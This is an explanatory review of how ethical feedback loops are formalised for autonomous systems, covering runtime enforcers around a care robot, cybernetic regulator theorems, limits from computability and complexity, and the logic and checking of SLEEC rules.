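# Formalising ethical feedback loops in autonomous systems: what current work has achieved

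## What is an ethical feedback loop?

An ethical feedback loop is a process that compares what a machine does, or is about to do, with an explicit ethical standard, and uses the result to correct the machine's behaviour, its training or the standard itself. Researchers build such loops for autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that choose their own actions based on what they sense, without a person approving each one. Examples include care robots, self-driving cars and some software agents. The standard has to be explicit. A designer who builds a careful robot has made an ethical choice, but there is no loop if the robot has no standard to compare its behaviour with.

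A room thermostat is an everyday example of a feedback loop. Somebody sets a target of 20 degrees, a sensor reads 18, and the device calculates the difference and switches on the heater. Control engineers write the target as r, the measurement at time t as y(t), and the difference as the error, e(t) = r − y(t). The sign of the error determines the direction of the correction and, in better controllers, its size determines the strength. As the room warms, the device repeats the comparison with new readings. This works because temperature is a single number, a cheap sensor can measure it, and hardly anyone disputes who may set the target. None of these conditions holds when the target is "respect the patient's wishes".

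### From cybernetics to a robot with a principle

The study of such loops goes back to cybernetics, which Norbert Wiener defined in 1948 as the scientific study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Problems with Abstract Observers* quotes that definition and argues that systems designed to behave ethically form their own branch of cybernetics. Spier (1996) compared ethics to part of a control system in the title of *Ethics as a control system component*, a piece in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, which he co-edited. Cybernetics later produced Mick Ashby's ethical regulator theorem, which lists nine conditions for a regulator to be both effective and ethical, according to ashby.info's *Ethical Systems & Ethical Cybernetics*.

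Researchers in machine ethics approached the same problem from artificial intelligence and philosophy. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007), a computer scientist and a philosopher, described the field's concern as making machines' behaviour towards people ethically acceptable, and argued for machines that represent their ethical principles explicitly. In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson (2010) reported programming Nao, a small humanoid robot, to remind a patient to take medicine and to decide what to do when the patient declined. To their knowledge, it was the first robot to rely on an ethical principle to determine its actions.

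Nao had to balance three duties: making sure the patient benefited from the medicine, preventing the harm of missing it, and respecting the autonomy of a competent adult. The Andersons gave a learning algorithm cases in which people had already decided what was right, and the algorithm derived a principle from them. Under that principle, Nao should challenge a patient's refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely set back the patient's welfare.

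The robot is a useful example because each part of the loop that is easy in a thermostat is hard in the robot, including sensing. Nao had no instrument for measuring harm or autonomy. An overseer, typically a physician, entered the time of the dose, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it, how long that harm would take to occur, the greatest good to expect and how long before that good was lost. The robot used those figures to calculate how far each duty was satisfied or violated over time. Much of what looks like moral perception was therefore a doctor's estimate, entered in advance. If the estimate was wrong, the loop would still run normally, using the wrong number.

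The target is no easier to define. A rule that forbids something gives only a yes or a no, without a distance or direction, so the loop can't calculate an error by subtraction. Designers can assign numbers instead, as the Andersons did, but each duty then has its own number. For example, one more reminder might score +1 for the patient's benefit and −1 for her autonomy, while waiting scores the reverse. Designers can't choose between these options by arithmetic alone, so somebody has to decide which duty gives way, and when.

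The remaining difficulty is deciding who that somebody should be. Anderson and Anderson relied on cases where most ethicists would agree, and held that machines should not make autonomous decisions without such agreement. A Robohub survey instead asked its readers about a scenario much like Anderson and Anderson's, in which an elderly woman refuses the medicine that her care robot offers. The survey's rationale was that debates about robot behaviour had mostly heard from academics, engineers and lawmakers. The two methods may produce different rules, since a physician may worry more about the missed dose and a future patient more about the nagging.

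### Monitors, enforcers and governors

Engineers usually state the standard as a set of norms. A norm is a statement that something is obligatory, forbidden or permitted in given circumstances, for example "after a refusal, the robot must not repeat the offer for 30 minutes". A system's conformance is the agreement between what it does and what its written norms require, so a robot can conform fully even if the norms are bad.

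A monitor observes a running system and reports whether a stated property holds, without changing the system. An enforcer is a monitor that can also change the system's behaviour. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, places run-time adaptation between the two. In adaptation, the monitor may let a violation happen and then act to limit the effects or prevent a repeat. An enforcer in the strict sense anticipates the violation and stops it. A thermostat is a slightly misleading model of this, since it acts only after the room has gone cold. A system that gives medicine must prevent a double dose rather than wait for the error to show up in the measurements.

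Enforcers sit between the system and its surroundings and can suppress, insert or replace events, as *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) describes. Suppression is enough to enforce a prohibition, but not an obligation. If the robot fails to call a nurse when it should, the enforcer has to make the call.

Cassar also gives the research literature's two minimum requirements for an enforcer, soundness and transparency. A sound enforcer always ensures that the system satisfies the stated property. A transparent one intervenes only when necessary, so that a well-behaved system runs as it would have run anyway, or in some equivalent way. An enforcer that switched the robot off at 9:59 every morning would be sound with respect to "do not pester the patient", but it would not be transparent, and it would prevent the robot from doing its job.

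Roboticists use a related term, "governor", for a separate module that assesses the actions a robot or agent proposes and removes or replaces the unacceptable ones. The best-known example is Ronald Arkin's ethical governor for armed robots, which *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) describes as suppressing, restricting or transforming lethal output to fit the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The term largely overlaps with "enforcer" and differs mostly in coming from robotics rather than software verification, though "governor" does imply a separate module that assesses actions before they are carried out. The Andersons' Nao had no governor in this sense, because the robot used the principle itself to select its actions.

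### One refusal, step by step

Most engineering work on these loops borrows a design from autonomic computing. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003), then at IBM, addressed computer installations that had grown too complex for people to administer. They proposed attaching an "autonomic manager" to each managed element, such as a printer, a database or a whole service. The manager monitors the element and its environment, analyses what it finds, plans a response and executes it, using shared knowledge throughout. This design is usually called MAPE-K, after the initials of monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrap a MAPE-K loop around an assistive robot to hold it to SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. Their enforcer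 bounds the robot's behaviour and leaves its ordinary decision-making to other software.

In an invented example of the cycle, a robot in a care home brings a patient her blood-pressure tablet at 10:00. Its task software is designed to get as many tablets taken as possible. An enforcer wrapped around that software applies three norms. The robot must offer the tablet at the prescribed time. After a refusal, it must wait 30 minutes before offering again, and it may make at most three offers. If four hours pass and the tablet is still in the tray, it must notify the nurse. When the robot makes its first offer, the patient says, "No, not today."

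- **Monitor.** The microphone picks up the words and a scale under the tray shows that the tablet is still there. The enforcer also reads the task software's next proposal, which is to repeat the reminder at 10:03, louder.
- **Analyse.** The enforcer compares the situation and the proposal with the norms. A reminder at 10:03 would break the 30-minute rule. The four-hour rule does not apply yet.
- **Plan.** Several conforming responses remain: wait until 10:32 in silence, ask once whether something is wrong and then wait, or fetch the nurse now. Nothing in the three norms ranks them, so the designer must have supplied some order of preference. In this robot, the order puts silent waiting at the top.
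- **Execute.** The enforcer deletes the 10:03 reminder and schedules a new offer for 10:32.
- **Knowledge.** The prescription, the norms and a log of the morning sit in a store that the other four steps share. The log now holds one offer and one refusal, without which the enforcer could not count to three.

The cycle runs again at 10:32, responding to whatever the patient does next. If she refuses twice more, the offers stop shortly after 11:00, and at 14:00 the enforcer sends the nurse a message even if the task software has not proposed one.

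The example is invented, but similar technology already exists. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026) describes ElliQ, a companion robot for older people that can keep track of a user's medications and notify a caregiver if the user is unwell.

### Three loops around the same robot

The intervention at 10:02 came from an enforcement loop, which checks actions while the system runs and blocks, replaces or adds actions. It works within seconds but does not change the task software, so after another refusal tomorrow, the software will again propose a louder reminder at once and the enforcer will again delete it.

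A training loop uses ethical judgements to change what a learning system will do in future. Suppose patients and staff rate how the robot handled each refusal, and the ratings feed into the next round of training. After enough rounds, the task software stops proposing the instant reminder, and the enforcer intervenes less often. But the software learns whatever the ratings reward. If only the nurses rate, and they mostly care about empty trays, the robot may learn to press patients harder in ways that no norm forbids. A training loop also needs a return path. The Andersons' algorithm learned its principle from human judgements, but it did so during software design, before the principle went into the robot, and nothing Nao later did could alter it.

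A revision loop changes the standard itself after experience, complaint or advice. Suppose the nurse arrives at 14:00 and learns that the patient refused because yesterday's tablet made her dizzy. The robot had followed its norms all morning, but it had left a person with a possible side effect waiting four hours for help because nobody who wrote the norms had thought of the case. The care home then adds an exception requiring the robot to ask for the reason after a first refusal and to call the nurse immediately if the patient mentions feeling ill. Better enforcement would not have revealed this fault, because it would only have applied the old rule more reliably. Training might have revealed it if someone's ratings reflected it, but the written norm would have stayed wrong.

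The loops also interfere with one another. Once the home changes the norm, ratings collected under the old norm still train the system to follow it.

### Hard limits and the room inside them

Some of the robot's norms should apply regardless of anyone's preferences. It must never hand out more than the prescribed dose or give one patient another's tablets. But how often it reminds patients can depend on their preferences, since one patient may welcome four reminders and another may resent a second.

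Research on self-adaptive systems, software that changes its own behaviour as conditions change, draws on the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. In the version used in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026), hard ethics consists of the non-negotiable constraints that law, regulation and safety impose. Soft ethics covers the choices left open within those constraints, where several courses of action may be defensible. The paper's example is a drone that monitors the environment. The drone must follow airspace rules, which belong to hard ethics. How much it should disturb wildlife or intrude on nearby residents to get better data is a question of soft ethics, and the acceptable answer may change with the season or the neighbourhood.

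Autili and colleagues conclude that designers cannot settle the soft part in advance, because information may be incomplete and even a clearly stated ethical requirement may have no single correct reading. They would have designers specify how a system acquires, represents, updates and enforces preferences, instead of fixing the preferences themselves. For the medicine robot, the designer would decide who may change the 30-minute figure, on what evidence and within what bounds, instead of choosing the figure. This seems right as far as it goes, but the hard question remains in another form, because a robot that adapts to expressed preferences also adapts to those of an impatient relative. The paper lists manipulation among its open questions and offers a research agenda, not a working system.

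The engineering usage also narrows Floridi's idea somewhat. *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (2024) describes hard ethics as what may contribute to making or shaping the law, and soft ethics as "post-compliance", the question of what to do once one has complied. On that reading, hard ethics can provide grounds for criticising a law, which an envelope copied from current law leaves out. Staying inside such an envelope therefore shows little more than that a robot is acting lawfully.

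### Five levels of evidence

Studies in this field can easily support the claim that a robot follows its rules while their titles suggest that it behaves ethically, which is a different claim. It helps to ask which of five things a study has evidence for. For the medicine robot, the five are as follows.

1. **The rules are consistent.** No situation arises in which one norm requires the robot to call the nurse and another forbids it.
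2. **A model of the design obeys the rules.** Formal verification, meaning mathematical proof or exhaustive checking of a model, finds no sequence of events in which the modelled robot makes a fourth offer.
3. **The running system obeys the rules in tests.** When actors refuse the tablet in front of the real machine, with its real microphone, it waits the full 30 minutes.
4. **The people affected judge the behaviour better.** Patients and nurses who have dealt with the robot both with and without the enforcer prefer it with.
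5. **Outcomes improve in regular use.** Over months on working wards, fewer patients come to harm from missed doses, and no more of them feel bullied, than on comparable wards without the enforcer.

Meeting a lower level does not guarantee meeting a higher one. The rules can be consistent while the software ignores them. A verified model does not include the faulty microphone that may make the real robot hear "not today" as "okay". Staged refusals come from people who know the script, so a robot can pass every test and still annoy everyone on the ward. Approval does not guarantee good outcomes either, since patients might well prefer a robot that gives up after one polite offer and be worse off for it. The first three levels cover only the rules and whether the system follows them, and the fourth is the first to consider anything else.

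On this scale, the Andersons' Nao reaches level 3 at most. Anderson and Anderson call it a first demonstration with only a few options to choose from, and their article reports no test figures or trial with patients. They later worked with Vincent Berenz on a successor, which they implemented both in simulation and on a physical robot (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018, *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*). A physical robot makes a level 3 test possible, but level 4 evidence would have to come from the people it reminds.

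## What can theory say about such loops in advance?

Trials on a ward take months, but a designer can answer some questions about a loop on paper before anyone builds the robot. These include whether the loop has enough responses for the situations it will meet, and whether any enforcer could hold it to a given rule. Cybernetics and theoretical computer science both offer general results on these questions, though some prove much less than their names suggest.

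### Enough responses, and a model

Under the law of requisite variety, proposed by W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, a regulator needs at least as many different responses as there are kinds of disturbance. The regulator is whatever part of a system keeps the outcomes acceptable. In the simplest version, there are D kinds of disturbance and R responses, and a given response never produces the same outcome for two different disturbances. Any one outcome can then arise from at most R disturbances, one per response, so the number of different outcomes cannot fall below D/R. Getting the same good outcome every time therefore requires R ≥ D.

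Suppose patients refuse their tablets for six different reasons and the robot can only wait, ask or call the nurse. Under those assumptions, at least two outcomes will occur, so some patients will not get the best one. Real cases need fewer responses, because calling the nurse deals equally well with dizziness, a rash and a suspected mix-up of tablets. Applying the law also requires someone to list the disturbances. The dizzy patient waited four hours because nobody had listed her case, and counting the robot's responses would not have revealed the omission.

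Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, asked whether a regulator also needs a model of the thing it regulates. In their setup, events S occur in the system with fixed probabilities, the regulator makes responses R, and each pair of event and response produces an outcome Z. They count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), is as low as possible. Entropy is zero when the same outcome happens every time and rises as the outcomes spread out.

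To prove the theorem, suppose an optimal regulator's responses to the same event sometimes lead to outcome 1 and sometimes to outcome 2. Shifting some probability towards whichever outcome is more likely overall would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to any one event must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it can use just one of them every time. The simplest optimal regulator thus has one fixed response to each event, which makes it a mapping from S to R.

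In the theorem, "model" means only that mapping. A two-line table that maps "refuses" to "wait" and "accepts" to "log it" could qualify. Conant and Ashby also acknowledge that there may be equally successful regulators that are not models, and call these unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, therefore object that the theorem does not establish its title's claim about *every* good regulator. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

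A more basic problem for ethics is that low entropy is not the same as a good result. A robot that made every patient miss every dose would have an outcome entropy of zero and so count as a perfect regulator. Virgo and colleagues avoid this by starting from a "good set" of acceptable states. In their version, an agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty collection of states that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can then always interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment, though the beliefs may be trivial. But the observer, who may be the robot's designer, has to settle the ethical question of which states are acceptable before the mathematics can be applied, because no measurement of the robot will reveal the good set.

 

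Conant and Ashby also distinguish two kinds of regulation. Error-controlled regulation, like the thermostat's, always leaves some variation. Cause-controlled regulation responds to the disturbance itself and can in principle be perfect. In their example, a cow starts generating heat when its skin senses cold air, before its blood has cooled. A medicine robot that reads yesterday's note about dizziness before offering today's tablet works the same way.

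### The ethical regulator theorem

In *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* (2020), Mick Ashby, archivist of the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive, combines both results with seven further conditions. He claims that nine requisites are necessary and sufficient for a regulator to be both effective and ethical. Six make it effective:

- **purpose**, meaning goals in a clear order of priority
- **truth** about the past and present
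- **variety** of possible actions
- **predictability** of the effects of those actions
- **intelligence** to choose the best one
- **influence** on the system

An ethical regulator also needs **ethics**, **integrity** and **transparency**. Its ethics are rules in a clear order of priority that can block any action. Integrity includes resistance to tampering. Transparency allows others to prove afterwards that the regulator followed the rules.

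He expresses the first six as a product:

Effectiveness = Purpose × Truth × Variety × Predictability × Intelligence × Influence

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, so a regulator that fails badly on one of them fails overall. He replaces Variety with (Variety − Ethics) for an ethical regulator, because ethical rules remove options. He concludes that politicians and businessmen who lie and cheat have an advantage over those who do not.

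None of these quantities has a unit or a method of measurement, and Mick Ashby himself holds that calculating meaningful values is neither necessary nor possible. He values the formula for the dependencies it captures. But without measurements there is no reason to multiply the factors rather than combine them by some other rule, and the choice of rule can change which regulator ranks higher. Suppose one regulator scores 0.9 on five factors and 0.4 on the sixth, while another scores 0.7 on all six. If the scores are multiplied, the first regulator scores higher, by about 0.24 to 0.12. If a regulator is only as good as its weakest part, the second scores higher, by 0.7 to 0.4. The subtraction in the formula is even harder to justify, since nobody has explained how to subtract a list of rules from a number.

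The claimed handicap is possible but does not follow from the theorem. If two regulators have the same goal and the same information, and one may choose only from a subset of the other's actions, its best option cannot be better than the other's. It can be just as good, though, if the best action is permitted. For example, a robot that may not lie to patients loses nothing if an honest explanation works best. The comparison also holds everything else fixed, whereas patients who catch a robot lying may stop accepting tablets from it, which is a loss of influence in the formula's terms.

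The proof adds little to the definitions. To show that each requisite is necessary, Mick Ashby asks readers to cover it on a diagram with a thumb and consider whether the remaining system could still be effective or ethical. For sufficiency, he says he has found no system that relies on a tenth requisite, and proposes to add one to the list if somebody finds it. Because the list can always be extended to absorb a counterexample, his claim is not a theorem in the mathematical sense. He also writes that the nine requisites guarantee ethical behaviour, but later that an ethically adequate system will sometimes violate an ethical constraint.

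Even a complete proof would show only that a system conforms to its rules. In a footnote to *Problems with Abstract Observers*, Mick Ashby equates an ethical regulator with a strictly law-abiding one and accepts that such a machine might blindly obey the laws of a dictatorship. He treats the quality of the laws as a matter for politics.

His case for the list as a design tool is better. He compares it to a restaurant inspection, in which an inspector checks hygiene, storage, waste and vermin instead of forming a general impression of the kitchen. For each requisite, evaluators ask how the system could fail or be subverted, how to improve it, and whether it is adequate, for a total of 27 questions. A designer of the medicine robot who is asked about truth might notice that a scale under the tray cannot distinguish a swallowed tablet from one in a pocket. The question about influence might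 lead her to consider what happens when the nurse's phone is off. One of Mick Ashby's cases is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software relied on a single sensor and forced two aircraft into fatal dives. The question about truth leads directly to that sensor, though hindsight makes it easier to ask. He also claims that the procedure improves on ad hoc reviews, whose results can depend on who performs them. Giving two teams the same robot and comparing their answers would be a simple way to test this.

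### Which rules an enforcer can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves that enforcers that watch a program run and halt it when it is about to break a rule can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule that some "bad thing" never happens. Formally, if a run breaks the rule, there is a step i such that every possible continuation of the first i steps also breaks it. "Never make a fourth offer" is a safety property because once the robot has made the fourth offer, nothing it does later can undo the violation.

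"Tell the family eventually" is not a safety property. However long the robot has stayed silent, it might still send the message tomorrow, so the violation never becomes definite and an enforcer never has a point at which it should step in.

"Tell the nurse within five minutes" is a safety property, because the rule has definitely been broken once five minutes pass without a message. But halting the robot doesn't prevent the violation, because the clock keeps running and a halted robot sends no messages. Schneider gives a similar example, a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. If the limit is a number of program steps instead of seconds, halting works, because an enforcer can stop the program from taking steps.

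Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) turned this into a general test in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating the actions an enforcer can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. One of their example rules forbids logins for three time units after a failure. This rule is enforceable because the enforcer can block the logins, even though it cannot prevent the failure. The medicine robot's 30-minute wait has the same form, with a refusal in place of the failure and a new offer in place of the login. Another example rule requires a delivery within three time units of a request, and an enforcer that can only halt the system cannot enforce it.

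Enforcers that can also insert and suppress actions are more powerful. Ligatti and others modelled these as edit automata and showed that they can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Suppose a seller must eventually provide any service that a customer has paid for. A halting enforcer can stop a dishonest seller from doing anything else but cannot make him deliver. An enforcer that controls the payment can withhold it until the customer has received the service.

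Insertion can also ensure that the medicine robot messages the nurse within five minutes. The enforcer in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) can insert an event just before time runs out if the system has not produced one itself. It cannot ensure that the nurse reads the message, because the guarantee covers only what the enforcer controls.

An inserting enforcer could also satisfy the rule about the family by sending a message at once. But that enforcer would not be transparent, and *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) calls a rule "transparently enforceable" only if an enforcer can guarantee it without needless intervention. With "eventually", intervention never becomes necessary, because waiting one more minute never breaks the rule. The designer therefore has to choose a deadline, say 24 hours. As Schneider points out, enforcing a stricter rule also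 enforces the weaker one but may forbid acceptable behaviour. Here, the deadline would forbid waiting 25 hours to send the message, which the original rule allows.

### Questions no program can always answer

An enforcer only has to check the next action, but checking in advance everything a program might ever do is in general impossible. The classic example is Alan Turing's halting problem. Suppose a program A could determine whether any program halts on a given input. Someone could then write a program B that reads a program's text and uses A to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. B loops forever if A's answer is "halts", and halts otherwise. Given its own text, B would halt exactly if it did not halt, so A cannot exist.

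In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) built an ethical dilemma on this result. An engineer with a criminal past delivers software for a railway switch. A robot must detain her if the software could ever send a trolley onto a track where people are working, and release her if it could not. The robot has the full source code, everything is deterministic, and one choice is clearly right. Yet no algorithm can make the right choice for every piece of software. For some software, any robot will either choose wrongly or never reach a decision, leaving an innocent engineer in custody indefinitely.

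Even when software is guaranteed to finish quickly, a robot cannot always determine whether some input would make the software execute a dangerous instruction. Englert and colleagues show this by placing an arbitrary program inside a wrapper that simulates only as many of the program's steps as the wrapper's input has digits. The wrapper always finishes quickly, but it reaches the dangerous instruction on some input if and only if the original program eventually halts. A robot that could check all inputs could therefore solve the halting problem.

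The result is correct but easy to overstate. It shows that no robot can be right about every program, but not how often a robot would be wrong about the programs it actually meets. Englert and colleagues concede that the hard cases may be rare and artificial, and make no claim about whether a human guard would do better. They recommend that manufacturers supply a specification and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets it. The robot would then only have to check a proof, which is routine, rather than find one. If the specification was right, a robot that released engineers only on seeing a valid proof would never release a guilty one, but it would continue to hold some innocent ones.

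Other questions have answers that a computer could find in principle but not in time. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates this with a salad bar. If good ingredients can taste terrible together, finding the best salad may mean considering every combination, and 30 ingredients allow 2³⁰ − 1 (1,073,741,823) of them. Checking one per second would take about 34 years. A robot choosing among 30 optional actions for a patient's day has the same problem if their effects interact. For example, a reminder and a call to the patient's daughter may each be harmless but together make the patient feel pressured.

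Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Stenseke finds intractable problems in all three main traditions in ethics. Judging actions by their outcomes requires comparing huge numbers of plans under uncertainty, following duties requires reasoning with general rules, and acquiring virtues, which he treats as a form of learning, requires too many examples. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. Most of these results concern worst cases and optimal answers, so they don't rule out a machine that is good enough. Stenseke himself describes a trade-off between optimality and efficiency.

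### What finite models cost

Engineers usually reply that real robots have finite memories and run for limited periods, so the question can be narrower. If the railway robot only has to determine what the switch software does on inputs of up to 100 binary signals, and the software always finishes, it can in principle try every input. That makes the question decidable, but there are more than 10³⁰ inputs.

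Basin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked whether a computer can determine in advance if a rule is enforceable. A computer can do this for any rule that a finite-state machine can express, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so all known methods may take exponential time in the worst case. No algorithm can do it for every rule in a richer class, the context-free languages.

The finite approach works well for a simple robot. A model of the medicine robot might track the minute (0 to 240), the number of offers (0 to 3), the minutes left to wait after a refusal (0 to 30), whether the tablet is in the tray and whether the nurse has been told. That gives at most 241 × 4 × 31 × 2 × 2 = 119,536 states, and a laptop can search them all for a fourth offer. Researchers have also applied this method, called model checking, to robot governors. With ten patients and one shared clock,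 the same model has up to about 2 × 10²⁹ states. Verification tools can often avoid visiting most of them, but designers also keep models small by leaving things out.

The small model leaves out details that may be ethically important. Its single event for "patient refuses" covers both the patient who dislikes the taste and the one whose last tablet made her dizzy. Adding the reason for each refusal would multiply the states again. Without it, the designer can prove that the robot never makes a fourth offer, but the robot cannot respond differently to a patient whom the tablet made dizzy.

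## How does an ethical principle become a rule a machine can check?

A model checker can prove that the medicine robot never makes a fourth offer, but someone first has to turn "respect the patient's wishes" into a limit of three offers. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and Arvind, 2022) presents a method for this step. The method produces SLEEC rules, each with a default response followed by exceptions in a fixed order. These exceptions, called hedge clauses, begin with "unless" and replace the default response with another.

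### A rule about curtains

Mirani's *Towards Incorporating Normative Requirements In Autonomous Systems Using Datalog* describes the method in five steps, using the example of a nursing-home robot that a resident asks to open the curtains. The people writing the rules first list the principles relevant to the robot's job, such as privacy and autonomy. They map these onto what the robot can sense and do, which may show that it needs another sensor. They then look for legal, social, cultural and other concerns in each task, decide which principle takes priority when two conflict, and reassess the resulting rule. They repeat the last three steps until nobody has another exception to add.

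The first version of the curtain rule has the robot open the curtains when the resident asks. But if she is undressed, she would be visible from outside, so an exception has the robot keep them closed and tell her why. A refusal could make things worse if she is already highly distressed, so a second exception has the robot open them anyway.

Much of this rule's appeal is that a lawyer or a nurse can read it and challenge it. The order of the exceptions reflects a moral decision that severe distress outweighs privacy. Someone could reasonably object that a highly distressed person may be the least able to judge whether she wants people in the street to see her undressed.

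The general form, with two exceptions, is:

when C0 then O0
unless C1 in which case O1
unless C2 in which case O2

Each C is a condition the robot can sense, and each O is something it must do or must not do. Here C0 is the request, C1 is "undressed" and C2 is "highly distressed".

### What "unless" means

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate this form into classical logic. The difficult word is "unless". Most people would take "the robot opens the curtains unless the resident is undressed" to mean also that the robot keeps them closed if she is. Troquard and colleagues argue that the sentence only suggests this. A speaker could add "and if she is undressed, it depends how distressed she is" without contradicting herself. So "A unless B" means only "if not B, then A", and the words "in which case" have to supply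 the other half:

O0 unless C1 in which case O1 = (¬C1 → O0) ∧ (C1 → O1)

The symbols ¬, ∧ and → mean "not", "and" and "if … then". Putting the second exception inside the first, and adding the request, gives the whole rule:

(C0 ∧ ¬C1 → O0) ∧ (C0 ∧ C1 ∧ ¬C2 → O1) ∧ (C0 ∧ C1 ∧ C2 → O2)

On this nested reading, the second exception matters only if the first one applies. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, give the same form a different meaning. In their version the last exception has priority, so a true C2 leads to O2 whatever C1 is. After a request, the four possible cases are:

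| Undressed (C1) | Highly distressed (C2) | Nested reading | Last exception has priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | O0: open | O0: open |
| yes | no | O1: keep closed and explain | O1: keep closed and explain |
| yes | yes | O2: open | O2: open |
| no | yes | O0: open | O2: open |

The readings differ only in the last row, and there the robot opens the curtains either way. They lead to different actions under a further exception. *Towards Efficient Norm-Aware Robots' Decision Making Using Datalog* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard) adds one for a home with many rooms, which says that the robot must not open the curtains if the resident who asks is in a different room from the window. If the last exception has priority, as it does in the paper, the robot must refuse when a dressed resident asks it to open her neighbour's curtains. On the nested reading, the later exceptions are not checked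 if the resident is dressed, so the robot opens the curtains.

Mirani notes that papers choose arbitrarily between the two readings, and calls the readings computationally equivalent. They may take the same effort to compute, but they can give different answers. If a care home moved its rules unchanged to a tool that uses the other reading, what its robot must do could change.

### Exceptions, conflicts and broken duties

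In classical logic, a new fact never removes an old conclusion. If a premise requires the robot to open the curtains whenever a resident asks, it must still open them after learning that she is undressed. Troquard and colleagues avoid this problem by writing every exception into the conditions, so the first line of the translated rule covers only residents who ask and are dressed. This works, but adding an exception requires changing existing lines.

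Defeasible logic keeps rules short by ranking them. One rule infers "open" from "asks", and a higher-ranked rule infers "do not open" from "undressed". A program concludes "open" only while no stronger rule applies, and withdraws that conclusion if one does. Getir Yaman and colleagues base their rule language on this idea.

Conflicts cause a different problem, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. If the rules implied both "open" and "not open", they would also imply that the robot must throw the tablets away. Troquard and colleagues avoid this by using two separate variables, o for an obligation to open and n for an obligation not to open, which can both be true without contradiction. For the same reason, a consistency check won't detect the conflict when a robot has both obligations unless somebody adds that o and n exclude each other.

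Some duties arise only after the robot has broken another one. The medicine robot must not give a patient someone else's tablet, but if it does, it must call the nurse at once. Philosophers call the second duty a contrary-to-duty obligation. Let w stand for giving the wrong tablet and c for calling the nurse. If a designer writes the duties as ¬w and w → c, giving a wrong tablet contradicts ¬w, and the rules then give no usable guidance about calling the nurse.

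Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, separates what ought to be true from what is true. It writes O(p) for "p is obligatory", and in the standard version O(p) holds if p is true in every ideal world. If w means "the robot has given the wrong tablet", then O(¬w) and w can both hold, which means the robot has broken a duty. But the robot never gives the wrong tablet in an ideal world, so ideal worlds don't determine what it should do after giving one. Later versions therefore add conditional obligations. If c means "the robot calls the nurse", then O(c | w) holds if c is true in the best of the worlds where w is true.

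The SLEEC language of Getir Yaman and colleagues uses a simpler device, the word "otherwise". One of their rules requires a firefighting drone that starts filming near a person to sound an alarm within two seconds, and otherwise to fly home. In the formal model, either response satisfies the rule. This is reasonable if the drone's loudspeaker is broken, but anyone who wants to count missed alarm deadlines has to check for them separately.

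### Checking rules two at a time

Getir Yaman and colleagues also built SLEECVAL, a tool that checks such rules and was later extended as SLEEC-TK. The tool turns each rule into a process in tock-CSP, a mathematical language for systems that exchange events. An event called "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time, here a second. Each process waits for its rule's trigger and then allows only behaviour that the rule permits.

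The tool tests two rules for conflict by running their processes together and searching for a point at which nothing can happen except, perhaps, the passing of time. For example, one rule requires a drone to go home within a minute if its battery is critical and the temperature is below 25 degrees. Another forbids it to go home for five minutes after sounding its alarm. The tool found a sequence in which the battery becomes critical, the alarm sounds 13 seconds later, and after another 47 seconds the drone is both required and forbidden to go home. A person could easily miss this conflict because the rules have different triggers and usually don't clash.

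A rule is redundant if it forbids only what another rule already forbids. For instance, "sound the alarm" adds nothing to "sound the alarm within two seconds" if both have the same trigger.

The researchers tried the tool on the drone and on a robot that helps a physically impaired person get dressed. They recruited five experts, one each in psychology and ethics; law and ethics; ethics; moral psychology and law; and engineering and goal modelling. The experts wrote rules separately, then held sessions to negotiate. The researchers also added rules of their own.

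| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from the experts | 13 | 14 |
| Rules from the researchers | 4 | 7 |
| Conflicts found | 8 | 3 |
| Redundancies found | 22 | 6 |
| Rules left after revision | 9 | 16 |
| Rules checked against the design | 2 | 5 |
| Rules the design broke | 1 | 1 |

The experts accepted every reported conflict and redundancy as genuine. The dressing robot's conflicts arose mainly because different experts had written the same rule with different names for the robot's capabilities, so the conflicts should not be read as moral disagreements. The drone's many redundancies came from several people writing similar rules for a machine that could do little. Few rules applied to the actual designs because the researchers had encouraged the experts to imagine extra capabilities.

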